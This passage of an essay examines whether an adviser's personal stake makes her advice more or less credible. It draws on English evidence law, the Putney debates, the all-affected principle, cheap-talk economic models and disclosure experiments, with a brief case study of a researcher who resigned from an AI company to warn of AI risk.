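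The rule also excluded evidence that nobody else could supply. If two neighbours agreed on a boundary with no one else present and later went to court over it, neither could testify about what they had agreed.

In *Rationale of judicial evidence, specially applied to English practice* (1827), the philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham attacked rules that barred witnesses with a stake in a case from testifying. He thought a court should exclude evidence only if the delay and expense of obtaining it would probably outweigh its value. An interested witness may lie, but he may also tell the truth, and a jury that knows about his interest can allow for it. Bentham considered secret motives, which no rule could detect, more dangerous.

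Parliament adopted this view in two steps. The Evidence Act of 1843, known as Lord Denman's Act, ended the exclusion of witnesses for having an interest. In the preamble, Parliament explained that the people who decide a case should have full information and judge for themselves how far to believe each witness. But the Act still excluded the parties. According to Hansard, a speaker in the House of Lords pointed out in April 1851 that courts had excluded parties only because of their interest. Once interest excluded nobody else, there was no reason left to exclude the parties. The following month The Spectator noted that the debate had also been changed by experience in the county courts, which heard small claims and already allowed parties to testify.

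The Evidence Act of 1851 let parties testify in most civil cases, though defendants in criminal trials generally could not until 1898. After these reforms, a lawyer could still ask a witness what he stood to gain, and the jury could believe him less because of the answer, but his interest no longer kept him from testifying. In effect, English law had rejected the strong form of the exclusion thesis and kept the weak one. The old restrictions were aimed at people with too much at stake, which is the opposite of Pericles and Taleb's concern about people with too little.

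The law remained strict about judges. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside a decision in favour of a canal company because the judge, Lord Cottenham, had owned shares in it. None of the Lords thought the shares had influenced him, but they wanted to uphold the maxim that no one should judge his own cause. A jury can discount what an interested witness says, whereas the losing side has to obey a judge even if he has an interest. An adviser is more like the witness, because somebody else decides whether to follow her advice.

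### What an outsider may not know

The best objection to this view is that an argument needs premises, and people who haven't lived through something may lack the right ones. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people things they can't learn any other way, and also change what they want. Having a child is one of her main examples. If she is right, a childless adviser may reason perfectly about a war and still leave out something a parent would know.

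A related argument comes from standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed from Marx's ideas about workers. They argued that people with less power can sometimes see things about a society that people at the top miss. A maid has to learn her employer's habits to keep her job, but he can live comfortably without learning hers. Standpoint theorists usually add that people have to gain this insight by thinking critically about their position, often together.

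Sheep farmers in Cumbria are a good example of what insiders can know. In 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl disaster onto their hills. Government scientists first expected the contamination to fall within weeks, because they relied on how caesium behaves in clay. But plants kept absorbing it from the hills' acidic, peaty soil, and restrictions on some farms lasted for decades. The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed the farmers, also described an experiment in which scientists kept sheep in fenced plots. The farmers warned that hill sheep do badly when fenced in, but the scientists ignored them and later abandoned the experiment.

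The farmers had a stake in the result, but they were right about the sheep because of their experience. A shepherd who had sold his flock and moved abroad would have known the same thing, while a banker who had just bought a farm would have had a stake without the knowledge. Krabbe and Walton also distinguish between accusing someone of a lack of concern, as the grandson does with the general, and accusing him of a lack of insight, as when someone replies that he has never been to the country he is talking about. Once the farmers had explained the problem with fences, the scientists could have checked it for themselves.

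With parenthood, too, having a stake is different from having the experience. The bereaved parents in Pericles' audience knew what it is like to love a son, though some of them no longer had one to lose. A man whose first child will be born tomorrow has a great deal at stake but, if Paul is right, doesn't yet know what being a parent is like. Her argument therefore supports listening to people who have been parents, whether or not their children are still in danger. It may also count against their advice, since becoming a parent changes what a person wants and may make it hard to remember how the choice looked before.

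A supporter of Pericles could answer that some knowledge can't be put into words, so the adviser can't state it as a premise for others to check. That is probably true of grief. The listener then has to take the adviser's word for what grief is like, and her experience makes her more credible on that subject. But that credibility would come from her experience rather than her stake in the outcome, and it wouldn't extend to groundwater or to whether to go to war.

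The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò accepts much of standpoint theory but criticises how people apply it. In a 2020 essay on deference, he describes meetings where people told to listen to the most affected defer to whichever member of a marginalised group is in the room. That person is often there because they have had an unusually privileged life. Táíwò, a Nigerian American professor, uses himself as an example. He also doubts that suffering reliably makes people wise. He prefers the approach taken in Flint, Michigan, where residents' experience led them to suspect that their water was poisoning them, and they worked with scientists to prove it. Officials couldn't dismiss the test results by questioning who the residents were.

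A farmer can tell the minister what it is like to live beside a waste site today, and people in the year 7000 may value some of the same things the farmer does. But an adviser would not learn what language those people will speak from having grandchildren or growing up in the valley.

### Moral experts

The minister must also decide how much risk people today may impose on people in the year 7000 in exchange for cheaper electricity. Measuring corrosion can't settle that. In "Moral Experts" (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that some people are better than others at answering such questions. Earlier philosophers, including C. D. Broad, had denied that moral philosophers know anything about right and wrong that other people don't. Singer replied that moral philosophers are trained to spot bad arguments and understand moral concepts, and that they can think about moral problems all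 day while most people have other work to do.

None of these advantages depends on having a stake. They should help most with arguments, which other people can check. It is harder to tell whether they make a philosopher's unsupported opinion more trustworthy. In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave philosophers moral dilemmas in different orders. The order affected their answers about as much as it affected other people's, and specialists in ethics did no better. This is a reason not to accept a philosopher's first answer on trust, but it doesn't refute Singer, because a quick survey doesn't test what philosophers would conclude after a year of careful thought.

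The British philosopher Alison Hills argues that people shouldn't settle moral questions on trust, even if they have found a reliable expert. In "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), she describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, Eleanor asks a trustworthy friend and believes him when he says that eating meat is wrong. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know this, but argues that Eleanor doesn't understand why it is wrong, so she can't explain her view or work out what it implies about leather shoes.

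Hills thinks acting well includes acting for the right reasons, which requires this kind of understanding. Eleanor may still ask her friend for advice if she treats it as something to think about. If Hills is right, a moral adviser should offer arguments for her listeners to assess, so the adviser's stake will matter very little. But people don't always assess the arguments they hear. Krügel and colleagues found that participants followed ChatGPT's moral advice about as readily when it came without reasons as when it came with them.

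Hills's argument is stronger for Eleanor's choice about her own dinner than for a minister's choice on behalf of millions. If the minister is bad at moral reasoning and knows that his adviser is good at it, reasoning for himself might help him understand his conclusion better but make him more likely to get it wrong. The people living above the site in the year 7000 will gain nothing from his understanding, so they would presumably prefer him to take her word for it.

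## The case that being affected gives a right to speak

The farmer whose fields lie over the waste site claims a say because the decision will affect him, whether or not he is right about the geology. On this view, a stake matters a great deal, but only in deciding who may take part.

### Who had a stake in England

English soldiers argued about this at Putney, outside London, in October 1647. The New Model Army had beaten King Charles I in a civil war and was working out what terms to offer him and Parliament. According to History of Parliament's *The Lords and the Putney Debates* (2023), the Levellers, a group of radicals with friends among the soldiers, surprised the commanders with a manifesto called *An Agreement of the People*. In its first article, they demanded that seats in Parliament be distributed according to the number of inhabitants. Henry Ireton, one of the commanders, suspected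 this meant giving a vote to every man living in England.

*Extract from the debates at the General Council of the Army, Putney* records Ireton's objection on 29 October that nobody has a right to choose lawmakers without "a permanent fixed interest in this kingdom". He meant one that its owner couldn't take elsewhere. A landowner can't carry his fields abroad, and a tradesman with the right to trade in one town can't use it in another. But a tenant who had paid full market rent for twenty years had no such interest, because he would be just as well off in another country. Dinarchus had the same reason for wanting Athenian leaders to own land.

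The size of the interest didn't matter to Ireton. Anyone with freehold land worth forty shillings a year could vote for his county's member of Parliament, and Ireton pointed out that such a voter had as great a voice as someone with £10,000 a year, which was 5,000 times as much.

Ireton was answering Colonel Thomas Rainsborough, who had just said that the "poorest he" in England "has a life to live as the greatest he". Rainsborough thought a man should have to obey a government only if he had a voice in choosing it. A poor man could lose his life under the law, and also in war, since the army conscripted only men without freehold land. Rainsborough's brother William, a major, added that his person was dearer to him than his estate. Another soldier, Edward Sexby, said that if men like him had no right in the kingdom, they had been "mere mercenary soldiers".

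Both sides therefore linked the vote to having something at stake, but disagreed about what counted. Ireton counted only what a man would have to leave behind if he emigrated, while Rainsborough counted the man's life. Ireton's test gave odd results. One officer mentioned a tanner in Staines who was worth £3,000 but could not vote, and another in Reading who was worth three horseskins and could.

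Ireton also feared that men without property would vote to take it from those who had it. Colonel Nathaniel Rich estimated that men without property outnumbered owners by five to one. Rainsborough answered that under the existing rule the propertied minority would enslave the majority.

Ireton also suggested that a man with no permanent interest might not have "so real a regard to the peace of the kingdom" as a man who had one. This is a different sort of claim, about whether poor men would vote well, and it needs evidence, as Pericles' remark about childless men does. Sexby thought the evidence pointed the other way, because poor soldiers had just saved the kingdom. John Wildman, who spoke for the Levellers, complained that the meeting had stopped asking what was just and had started making prophecies. He had a point, since a man who has a right to vote doesn't usually lose it because somebody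 expects him to use it badly.

### Everyone who is affected

Rainsborough wanted a vote for everyone who had to obey the law. This rule excludes people whom a decision harms but does not bind. If a German waste site leaked into a river that flows into another country, the people drinking the water there would never have been subject to German law.

Many political theorists prefer a broader rule, the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, define it as the view that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it, and trace it to a maxim of Roman law that what touches all alike must have the approval of all. The American political scientist Robert Dahl revived it in 1970. He thought it was probably the best general rule anyone would find for deciding whom to include, but he saw that it could require including people in other countries.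 A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

In 2007 the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that the all-affected principle leads much further than that. His reasoning, as Lagerspetz (2015) explains in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, is that nobody can tell who a decision will actually affect until it is made, so a government can't use that test to choose the voters.

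Suppose waste must go either to a valley or to a stretch of coast, and the residents of each would vote to send it to the other. If only one group votes, the waste goes to the other, so the vote turns out to have been given to the wrong group, because the people affected had none.

The obvious remedy is to include everyone whom any of the options might affect, but once possible effects count, almost anyone could be affected by almost any decision. The government could also have put a third site on the list, paid another country to take the waste, or spent the money on hospitals or foreign aid. Goodin accepted this conclusion. In a passage Lagerspetz quotes from his article, he said that ideally nearly everyone alive would have a vote on nearly every decision, wherever it was made. He agreed that this is impractical and looked for arrangements that might come close, such as international rules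 for compensating outsiders whom a country harms.

Lagerspetz thinks that a principle with this result can't tell people where to draw the boundaries of an electorate, which is what they wanted it for. He also rejects Goodin's view that including too many people does no harm. Goodin had reasoned that voters with no interest at stake will vote at random and cancel one another out. In Lagerspetz's example, a decision affects 1,000 people, but a million others can also vote on it.

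Even if the million all voted by tossing coins, their votes wouldn't cancel out exactly. The gap between yes and no would typically be around 1,000, so the thousand people affected would lose about one time in six even if they all voted the same way. Real voters also have prejudices. If 50.1% of the million leaned against the people affected, that majority of 2,000 could outvote them.

Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, proposes a narrower rule that would include people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and the capacity to make. Under this rule, Germany probably wouldn't have to hold a worldwide referendum on its hospitals. The rule does less to exclude people in the distant future, because a government that licenses a waste site based on a 10,000-year forecast can hardly claim that it couldn't foresee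 any effect on them.

### People who can't turn up

If each generation in the valley has 2,000 people and lasts 30 years, about 670,000 people will live above the canisters over 10,000 years. Good canisters will almost certainly outlast the first 2,000 people. The people most likely to drink contaminated water are among the other 668,000, who cannot come to the hearing.

A rule that only affected people may speak would leave most of the people it is meant to protect unheard, because they cannot speak for themselves. Even the strictest version of the rule has to make an exception that lets outsiders speak for these people, who have the largest claim to be heard.

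Lagerspetz doubts that speaking for people who don't exist yet gives them any part in the decision. They can't authorise anyone to represent them, whereas a client chooses a lawyer and can dismiss her. He thinks appointing someone to represent their interests might still lead to morally better decisions, though not because they have a right to take part.

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius is more hopeful. In *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, he distinguishes democracy as an ideal from democracy as a method of making decisions. People can judge a method by how well it serves an ideal, even if no one could put that ideal into practice. Elsewhere he imagines "guardian angels" who would vote in the interests of future people. According to Bowman (2022), in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, Arrhenius found that with such voters, some versions of the all-affected principle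 would lead to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being.

For example, suppose each guardian gets votes in proportion to what its charge stands to gain or lose. Each of the 2,000 people alive now would gain 10 from a cheaper canister, and each of the 668,000 later residents would lose 1. The living would cast 20,000 votes for it and the guardians 668,000 against, so the option with the greater total benefit would win. The living would be outvoted on most questions of this kind, however strongly they felt. Policies also affect how many people are born, so the number of guardians would depend on the result, and Goodin's problem would return.

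Nobody can appoint angels, so reformers have proposed two kinds of human substitute.

### Votes cast by parents

In 1986 the demographer Paul Demeny suggested giving children votes and wrote, "let custodial parents exercise the children's voting rights until they come of age". He raised the idea only briefly, at the end of an article about low birth rates, according to the Library of Congress' *Family Voting as a Solution to Low Fertility* (2018). Corak's *How to give children the vote* (2012) describes the scheme as giving each parent an extra half vote per child, so a mother of three would cast two and a half votes. Groups of German members of parliament proposed something similar in 2003 and 2008, without success, and J. D. Vance endorsed the idea in 2021.

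Corak's argument is about fairness to children. Governments must choose between spending on schools and spending on other things, and schoolchildren have no votes. Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025), two American law professors, likewise treat parents as proxies for their children. This view responds to the usual complaint, made in The Dartmouth's *Vance's parental voting threatens democracy* (2024), that another voter would have a greater voice than you just for having more children. If the extra votes belong to the children, each person still has one vote, and parents only cast their children's votes for them.

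The reply works only if parents vote in their children's interests. A parent marks all the ballots herself, and nobody can check whether she thought about her children. In a valley with 1,000 adults, of whom 400 are parents with 600 children between them, parents would have 40% of the votes now and 62.5% under Demeny's scheme. If they used the extra votes to advance their own interests, the children would gain nothing and the childless would lose their majority.

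People have used the same reasoning to keep others from voting. At Putney the Leveller Maximilian Petty was willing to exclude servants and apprentices because they would be afraid to displease their masters, and because they "are included in their masters". In 1820 the philosopher James Mill argued that women didn't need votes because their fathers' or husbands' interests included theirs. Most women who later got the vote used it. A two-year-old, unlike these women, can't vote for herself, but a sixteen-year-old probably could.

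Two other proposals avoid relying on parents. In a reply to their critics, Kleinfeld and Sachs describe a plan by the legal scholar Nicholas Stephanopoulos to give young adults' votes more weight in districts with many children. In an average district, each vote cast by someone aged 18 to 29 would count as 1.7 votes. This assumes that a childless 20-year-old student wants much the same from the government as a six-year-old, which seems no safer than assuming that parents want what is good for their children. Another critic, Joseph Fishkin, would lower the voting age to fourteen, which would let teenagers speak for themselves but would not help younger children.

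None of these schemes extends far into the future. A girl born in 2026 will be able to vote for herself in 2044 and will probably have died by 2120. Her mother's extra vote might improve her school and perhaps the climate in her old age, but it gives no vote to anyone in the year 7000. If the family lives in the valley, her mother may well use the extra vote to support sending the waste to the coast.

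### Trustees for future people

The second remedy is to appoint an official to speak for future people. Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner under a 2015 law that requires ministers, councils, health boards and other public bodies to meet present needs without making it harder for future generations to meet theirs. The commissioner advises these bodies, reviews how well they consider the long term and makes recommendations, but can't veto decisions or impose fines. A body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or finds another way to achieve the same end, and it must publish its response.

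Sophie Howe, who held the post from 2016 to 2023, is best known for opposing a motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion and crossed protected wetlands. A public inquiry supported the road, but the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it in 2019. He cited the cost and the damage to the environment, so it is hard to say how much Howe influenced the decision. In 2020 she used her formal review power for the first time, to examine how nine public bodies bought goods and services.

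The law has proved much weaker in court. In 2019 a judge refused to let campaigners use it to challenge the closure of a school in the Afan Valley, because the law's duties were too general for individuals to enforce.

Derek Walker succeeded Howe in 2023 for a seven-year term. The commissioner must publish a report before each Welsh election. In his 2025 report, Walker asked for protected budgets for preventing problems instead of treating them later. The winner of the May 2026 election was free to refuse. The record up to that election suggests that a commissioner can make politicians explain themselves and may sometimes change a close decision, but can't make them put future people first.

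A commissioner for future generations would be more effective with a veto, but voters would then have to obey an official whom neither they nor the people she speaks for chose. Voters can also get rid of her, and future generations, who have the most to lose from that, can't object. Israel's parliament set up a commission for future generations in 2001 and let it lapse after one five-year term. Hungary created a parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2008, and a few years later reduced the post to a deputy in a general ombudsman's office.

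A trustee must also work out what future people would want. Howe could reasonably say that they would rather have the wetlands than the motorway. Someone else could say, just as sincerely, that they would rather inherit a richer country with better roads. Neither can point to instructions from future people, and nor can participants in experiments who speak for future generations.

Parents get Demeny's extra votes because of their attachment to particular children, but people normally choose a trustee for having no private interest in what she looks after. English courts have been strict about such interests since at least 1726. In a case decided that year, a trustee held the lease of a London-area market for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The Lord Chancellor made him hold it for the child, even though the child could never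 have obtained it. He feared that if trustees could profit in this way, few leases would get renewed for children.

A government choosing a trustee for people in the year 7000, who have more at stake than anyone alive, would follow the same principle and pass over both the head of the drilling company and the grandmother from the valley. The geologist would be a strong candidate, even though Pericles would have refused her advice about a war because she has no children.

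### The engineer and the landowner

Wales has given its commissioner a right to be heard, but that doesn't make her traffic forecasts accurate. People often confuse having a right to be heard with being reliable, as Ireton did when he suggested that men without land cared less about peace.

Suppose that in 1647 a Dutch engineer visiting the English fens for the summer warns a village that its sea bank will fail within ten years. Ireton would refuse him a vote on whether to repair the bank because he owns nothing there, and Rainsborough, who claimed the vote for men born in England, would probably refuse him too. But if he has inspected forty sea banks and has usually been right about them, the villagers would be foolish to ignore him.

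A landowner whose family has farmed behind a sea bank for two centuries says the bank is perfectly sound. Ireton and Rainsborough would both give him a vote, because he will lose his land and perhaps his life if the bank breaks. But his stake doesn't show that he is right about the bank. He may never have looked at its foundations, and he has a reason to call it sound, since he would have to pay for much of the repair.

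Even if the engineer is right, he isn't entitled to make the villagers pay to repair the bank. The landowner can vote against the repair even if he is wrong, but his youngest children, who will live behind the bank for longer than he will, can't vote.

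## What a stake tells a listener who must take advice on trust

The villagers can't see the foundations of their sea bank, so they have to decide whether to believe the engineer without checking his reasons. Crawford and Sobel built the standard economic model of this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, the listener knows exactly what the adviser wants but can't test what she tells him.

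### Why exact advice fails and vague advice works

Suppose a minister must decide how deep to bury nuclear waste. The best depth depends on the rock, and as far as he knows, it is equally likely to be anywhere between 400 and 550 metres. A geologist has surveyed the rock and knows the answer. She sends him a message, at no loss to herself, and he picks a depth. His loss is the square of his error, so missing by 20 metres is four times as bad as missing by 10. Her loss works the same way, except that her ideal depth is a little greater than his, because people will blame her for a leak and she doesn't pay for the digging.

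Economists usually put the range on a scale from 0 to 1. If the best depth is *θ* and the minister digs to *a*, his payoff is −(*a* − *θ*)² and hers is −(*a* − *θ* − *b*)², where *b* measures the conflict between them. When *b* is 1/20, she wants the hole 7.5 metres deeper than he does.

If the minister believed any exact figure the adviser gave him, she would add 7.5 metres to the true depth. He knows that, so he would subtract 7.5 metres, and she would then add 15. She therefore has no reliable way to tell him the exact depth. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) notes that the adviser in this model can pass on everything she knows only if *b* is zero.

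Vague messages can work because they prevent small exaggerations. Suppose she can say only "shallow" (400 to 420 metres), "medium" (420 to 470) or "deep" (470 to 550), and the minister digs to the middle of the range she names, which is 410, 445 or 510 metres. If the best depth is 460, she would like him to dig to 467.5. She truthfully says "medium", because 445 is closer to the depth she wants than the 510 she would get by saying "deep".

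The boundaries have to fall where she doesn't mind which message she sends. If the best depth is 470, for example, she wants 477.5, which is exactly halfway between 445 and 510. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course, derives a rule from this condition that makes each range longer than the one below it by 4*b*, or 30 metres here. With *N* messages, these extra lengths add up to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. If the shortest range has length *ℓ*, the ranges fill the whole scale when

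*Nℓ* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1.

Since *ℓ* must be greater than zero, *N* messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. The largest whole number *N* that meets this condition therefore sets the limit on how much the geologist can convey.

| Conflict (*b*) | Extra depth she wants | Most messages possible | Boundaries between messages | Minister's typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
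| 1/20 | 7.5 m | 3 | 2/15 and 7/15 (420 m and 470 m) | 19 m |
| 1/10 | 15 m | 2 | 3/10 (445 m) | 26 m |
| 1/4 | 37.5 m | 1 | none | 43 m |

*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) also works through the middle case. In the last row, two messages are possible only if 2 × 2 × 1 × 1/4 is less than 1, and it is exactly 1. The geologist knows the best depth to the metre and wants a hole only 37.5 metres deeper, yet nothing she says can help the minister. He digs to 475 metres, as he would have if she had never surveyed the rock.

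The conflict hurts her too. Her average loss is always the minister's plus *b*², so she does worse whenever he learns less. She would therefore gain if she could commit, before starting her survey, to telling the truth.

These figures are the best the two of them can do. Wolitzky points out that another outcome is always possible, in which the minister ignores every message, so the adviser has no reason to make them informative. But when researchers have had people play similar games for money, the messages have carried some information even where the model predicts none, perhaps because many people dislike lying.

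### Alignment and size

Multiplying the geologist's payoff by 1,000 makes every metre of error 1,000 times as bad for her, but it doesn't move the boundaries. At 470 metres she still finds 445 and 510 equally good, since both have become 1,000 times worse. The same is true for any positive multiplier. A minister who learns only that his adviser has a great deal at stake has therefore learned nothing about how much to believe her. He needs to know how far her favourite outcome is from his, which is close to Hobbes's first condition for a good counsellor.

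The size of a stake matters when an adviser has several that pull in different directions, because their relative sizes determine *b*. Suppose the geologist's fear of blame makes her want 30 metres of extra depth, or 1/5 on the scale, but she also gets a bonus that is larger the closer the minister comes to the best depth. If both stakes have the same weight, she wants 15 metres of extra depth, so *b* is 1/10 and she can send two messages. If the bonus has three times the weight of the blame, *b* falls to 1/20 and she can send three. Doubling both stakes would not change *b* or the number of messages.

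People who want advisers to have children or money at risk are proposing to add to the stakes an adviser already has. In this model, a new stake helps if it brings the adviser's preferences closer to the listener's. If the geologist had grandchildren living above the repository, she would probably want an even deeper hole at public expense, so she would be less believable on this question.

### An adviser with nothing at stake

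If the geologist's payoff is multiplied by zero, she doesn't care how deep the hole is, so every message is equally good for her. Even the slightest preference for honesty is then enough to make her report the exact depth. *The Economics of Advice* (2011) similarly assumes that a purely professional adviser's only objective is to provide truthful information.

On the question of depth, the minister can learn more from a childless geologist who will be dead before the digging starts than from a colleague with a large stake and a small conflict. This counts against the strong form of the exclusion thesis.

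Her honesty is fragile, though, because a slight preference for something else would also decide what she says. If she enjoys the minister's approval a little more than telling the truth, she will tell him what he hopes to hear. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, experts tended to recommend whatever the decision-maker already favoured, even when everyone knew the experts were unbiased. The decision-makers discounted the advice, so they seem to have realised this.

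A slight preference for honesty is no longer enough once an adviser has a conflict of interest. *Truth and Deception* (2026) considers an adviser who wants the listener to form as high an estimate as possible but dislikes giving him a false one. The conflict between them is proportional to 1/*e*, where *e* is the strength of her dislike, so doubling that dislike halves the conflict. If that is right, a minister could learn as much from finding out whether an adviser has lied before as from finding out what she owns.

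### When a larger stake helps

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser already knows the answer, but real advisers usually have to work to find it. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015) gives the example of an investment banker advising a client on whether to buy a firm. The banker has little idea what the firm is worth until she has a research team study it.

Suppose the geologist must say which of two sites is safer. Her current knowledge gives her a 0.6 chance of being right. Another month of study would raise that to 0.9, but would take time and trouble that she counts as a loss of 1 unit. If being right makes her better off by *s* units, the study raises her expected gain by 0.3 × *s*. An adviser moved only by her stake will therefore do the study if *s* is more than 1/0.3, or about 3.33.

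The minister gets advice that is right 60% of the time if the adviser's stake is 3, and 90% of the time if it is 4. Raising the stake further, even to 4,000, doesn't improve the advice, because she has no more studying to do.

Few advisers are motivated only by their stakes. If the geologist finds rock so interesting that the burden of a month's study is only 0.3 for her, a stake of just over 1 is enough. If the government pays her for the month, she may need no stake at all, though the minister then has to make sure that she does the work. Someone who did the relevant research 20 years ago, for other reasons, needs no motivation to do it now.

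A stake that conflicts with the listener's interests is a poor substitute for pay. An adviser whose *b* is 1/4 can't influence the minister's choice of depth, so her stake gives her no reason to study the rock. If her conflict is smaller, she may study hard but tell him only "medium" or "deep".

In the model, a minister who can't check the reasons therefore has two good kinds of adviser. One has a stake that is aligned with the minister's interests and large enough to make investigating worthwhile. The other has no stake, but is paid to study the question and would rather not lie.

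### Statements against interest

In the three-message example, the minister can place the best depth within a range of 20 metres if the geologist says "shallow", but only within a range of 80 if she says "deep". He knows that she leans towards deep holes, so he learns most when she recommends a shallow one. As Wolitzky describes it, a biased adviser can credibly "confess".

A statement against interest is a claim that would harm the speaker if people believed it. Suppose a geologist owns shares in the company that will dig the repository. She calls a safe site safe 95% of the time, but she calls an unsafe site safe 60% of the time. If the minister starts out 50% confident that the site is safe, her approval should raise his confidence only to 61%. But she calls an unsafe site unsafe 40% of the time and a safe site unsafe only 5% of the time, so if she says, against her interest, that the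 site is unsafe, he should be 89% sure that it is.

The geologist described earlier, who has no stake, calls a safe site safe 90% of the time and an unsafe one safe 30% of the time. If she condemned a site, the minister would be 88% sure it was unsafe, so the shareholder's condemnation is slightly better evidence than hers. The minister would still be better off hiring her, because the shareholder calls an unsafe site safe 60% of the time.

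American federal courts use the same idea. They normally exclude second-hand reports of what somebody said, but they can admit one when the speaker isn't available to testify and the remark was so damaging to his own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it.

To use this reasoning, a listener has to know all the speaker's interests. The shareholder who condemns one site may own more shares in the company that would dig the other. Somebody who admits a small fault may hope that people will then believe him about something larger.

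### A resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September 2026. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this is "not a marketing stunt."

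Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, wrote that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested (become his to keep). He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He may have been answering the suspicion that AI companies benefit from warnings about AI's dangers because the warnings make their products sound powerful. If they do, an employee who owns shares has something to gain by frightening people.

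Mills reported that he still owns equity in OpenAI. Whether that gives him a reason to exaggerate depends on how his warning affects OpenAI's value. If talk of extinction attracts investors, he stands to gain from it, but if it leads to strict regulation, he was speaking against his own interest. A listener can't easily tell which is the case, or therefore which way to correct for his remaining stake.

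Coxon's sacrifice is better evidence. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed that an adviser can sometimes convey more if she can also visibly destroy some of her own money, and Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (2005) builds on their work. For the sacrifice to convey anything, it must be worth making for an adviser with one message but not for an adviser with another. Coxon's case fits this condition fairly well. Shares in an AI company are worth less to someone who expects the industry to cause a disaster within a few years than to someone who expects it to prosper, so a person who didn't believe the warning would have had more reason to stay for another two months.

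Coxon's decision to give up his shares is good evidence that he is sincere, but not that he is right, as with the geologist who resigned to warn of a leak in the year 5000. A researcher who was just as frightened but mistaken would have given up the same shares.

His warning also contains two claims, one about what people at Anthropic believe and one about whether they are right. He is in a better position to know the first, because he worked with the people he described. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads Anthropic's alignment science, or research on making AI systems do what people intend. Hubinger publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. A listener therefore has good reason to accept that some senior people at Anthropic believe this. To decide whether they are correct, the listener would have to look at their arguments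 and how well they have predicted AI's progress so far.

Coxon also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, and told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. Both statements made his story less dramatic. Someone who only wanted to alarm people would probably have left them out, so they are more believable coming from him than they would be from the company.

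### Telling the listener about a conflict

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to make the adviser disclose it. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah found that nearly every policy on such conflicts relies on disclosure, as do large parts of the American laws passed after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s and the 2008 financial crisis.

Crawford and Sobel's model gives a reason to expect little from disclosure. The minister in the model knows the geologist's conflict exactly and allows for it correctly, but he learns nothing once *b* reaches 1/4. Disclosure can stop him from being fooled, but it can't give him the information she has a reason to keep vague.

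Real listeners also make mistakes. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess how much money was in jars of coins. The guessers saw the jars only from a distance, but got advice from other participants who could look closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Some of the guessers whose advisers earned more from high guesses were told about that incentive, and the rest were not.

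People who knew about the adviser's incentive still didn't discount the biased advice as much as they should have, and disclosing the incentive made advisers exaggerate more. Cain and colleagues suggest that an adviser who expects people to discount her advice inflates her figure to make up for it, and feels entitled to do so because she has given fair warning.

Disclosing a stake can leave the listener worse off. In a hypothetical case, a jar holds $20. Without disclosure, the adviser says it holds $24, and the listener subtracts $2 to be cautious and guesses $22. With disclosure, the adviser says $28, and the listener subtracts $4 and guesses $24. Although he discounts the advice by twice as much, his error rises from $2 to $4.

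*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both ways disclosure might make advisers more biased. A further study again found that disclosure could backfire.

Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, later ran another experiment with coin jars, this time with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. The second conclusion should reassure someone choosing among a dozen mortgage brokers more than a minister who may have only two or three qualified geologists to choose from and must decide before learning whose recommended site leaks.

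Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) review the disagreement in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* Some researchers think that feedback, penalties and professional norms prevent the bad effects of disclosure outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker answer that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor who recommends an operation she will be paid to perform usually believes her patient needs it. The patient can see that she is sincere, so he may not discount her advice even after she tells him about the fee.

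Cain is an author of both the original experiment and the review, so his reputation is at stake in the result. Still, the objection is reasonable, and a reader can check it by looking at how obvious the lie was in each experiment.

Giving an adviser and her listener information about her can also change how much they disagree. Kishishita and Tsujita (2026), in *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication*, study a firm that has assessed an employee's potential and must decide whether to tell her and her manager. A good assessment makes her keener on ambitious projects than her manager is, so he has less reason to believe her when she says a particular project is promising. In their model, the firm should reveal everything if the conflict between employee and manager is very small, or if it is very large, because the manager then learns nothing from her anyway. In between, the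 firm can do better by withholding some of the assessment.

A minister should still want to know about the geologist's shares. Knowing about them gives him a reason to get a second opinion, and having to disclose them may lead her to sell them before she gives her advice. But if he only lowers her estimate a little and goes ahead, he may be no better off than if he had never known about the shares.

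### Whether stakes affect what an adviser knows

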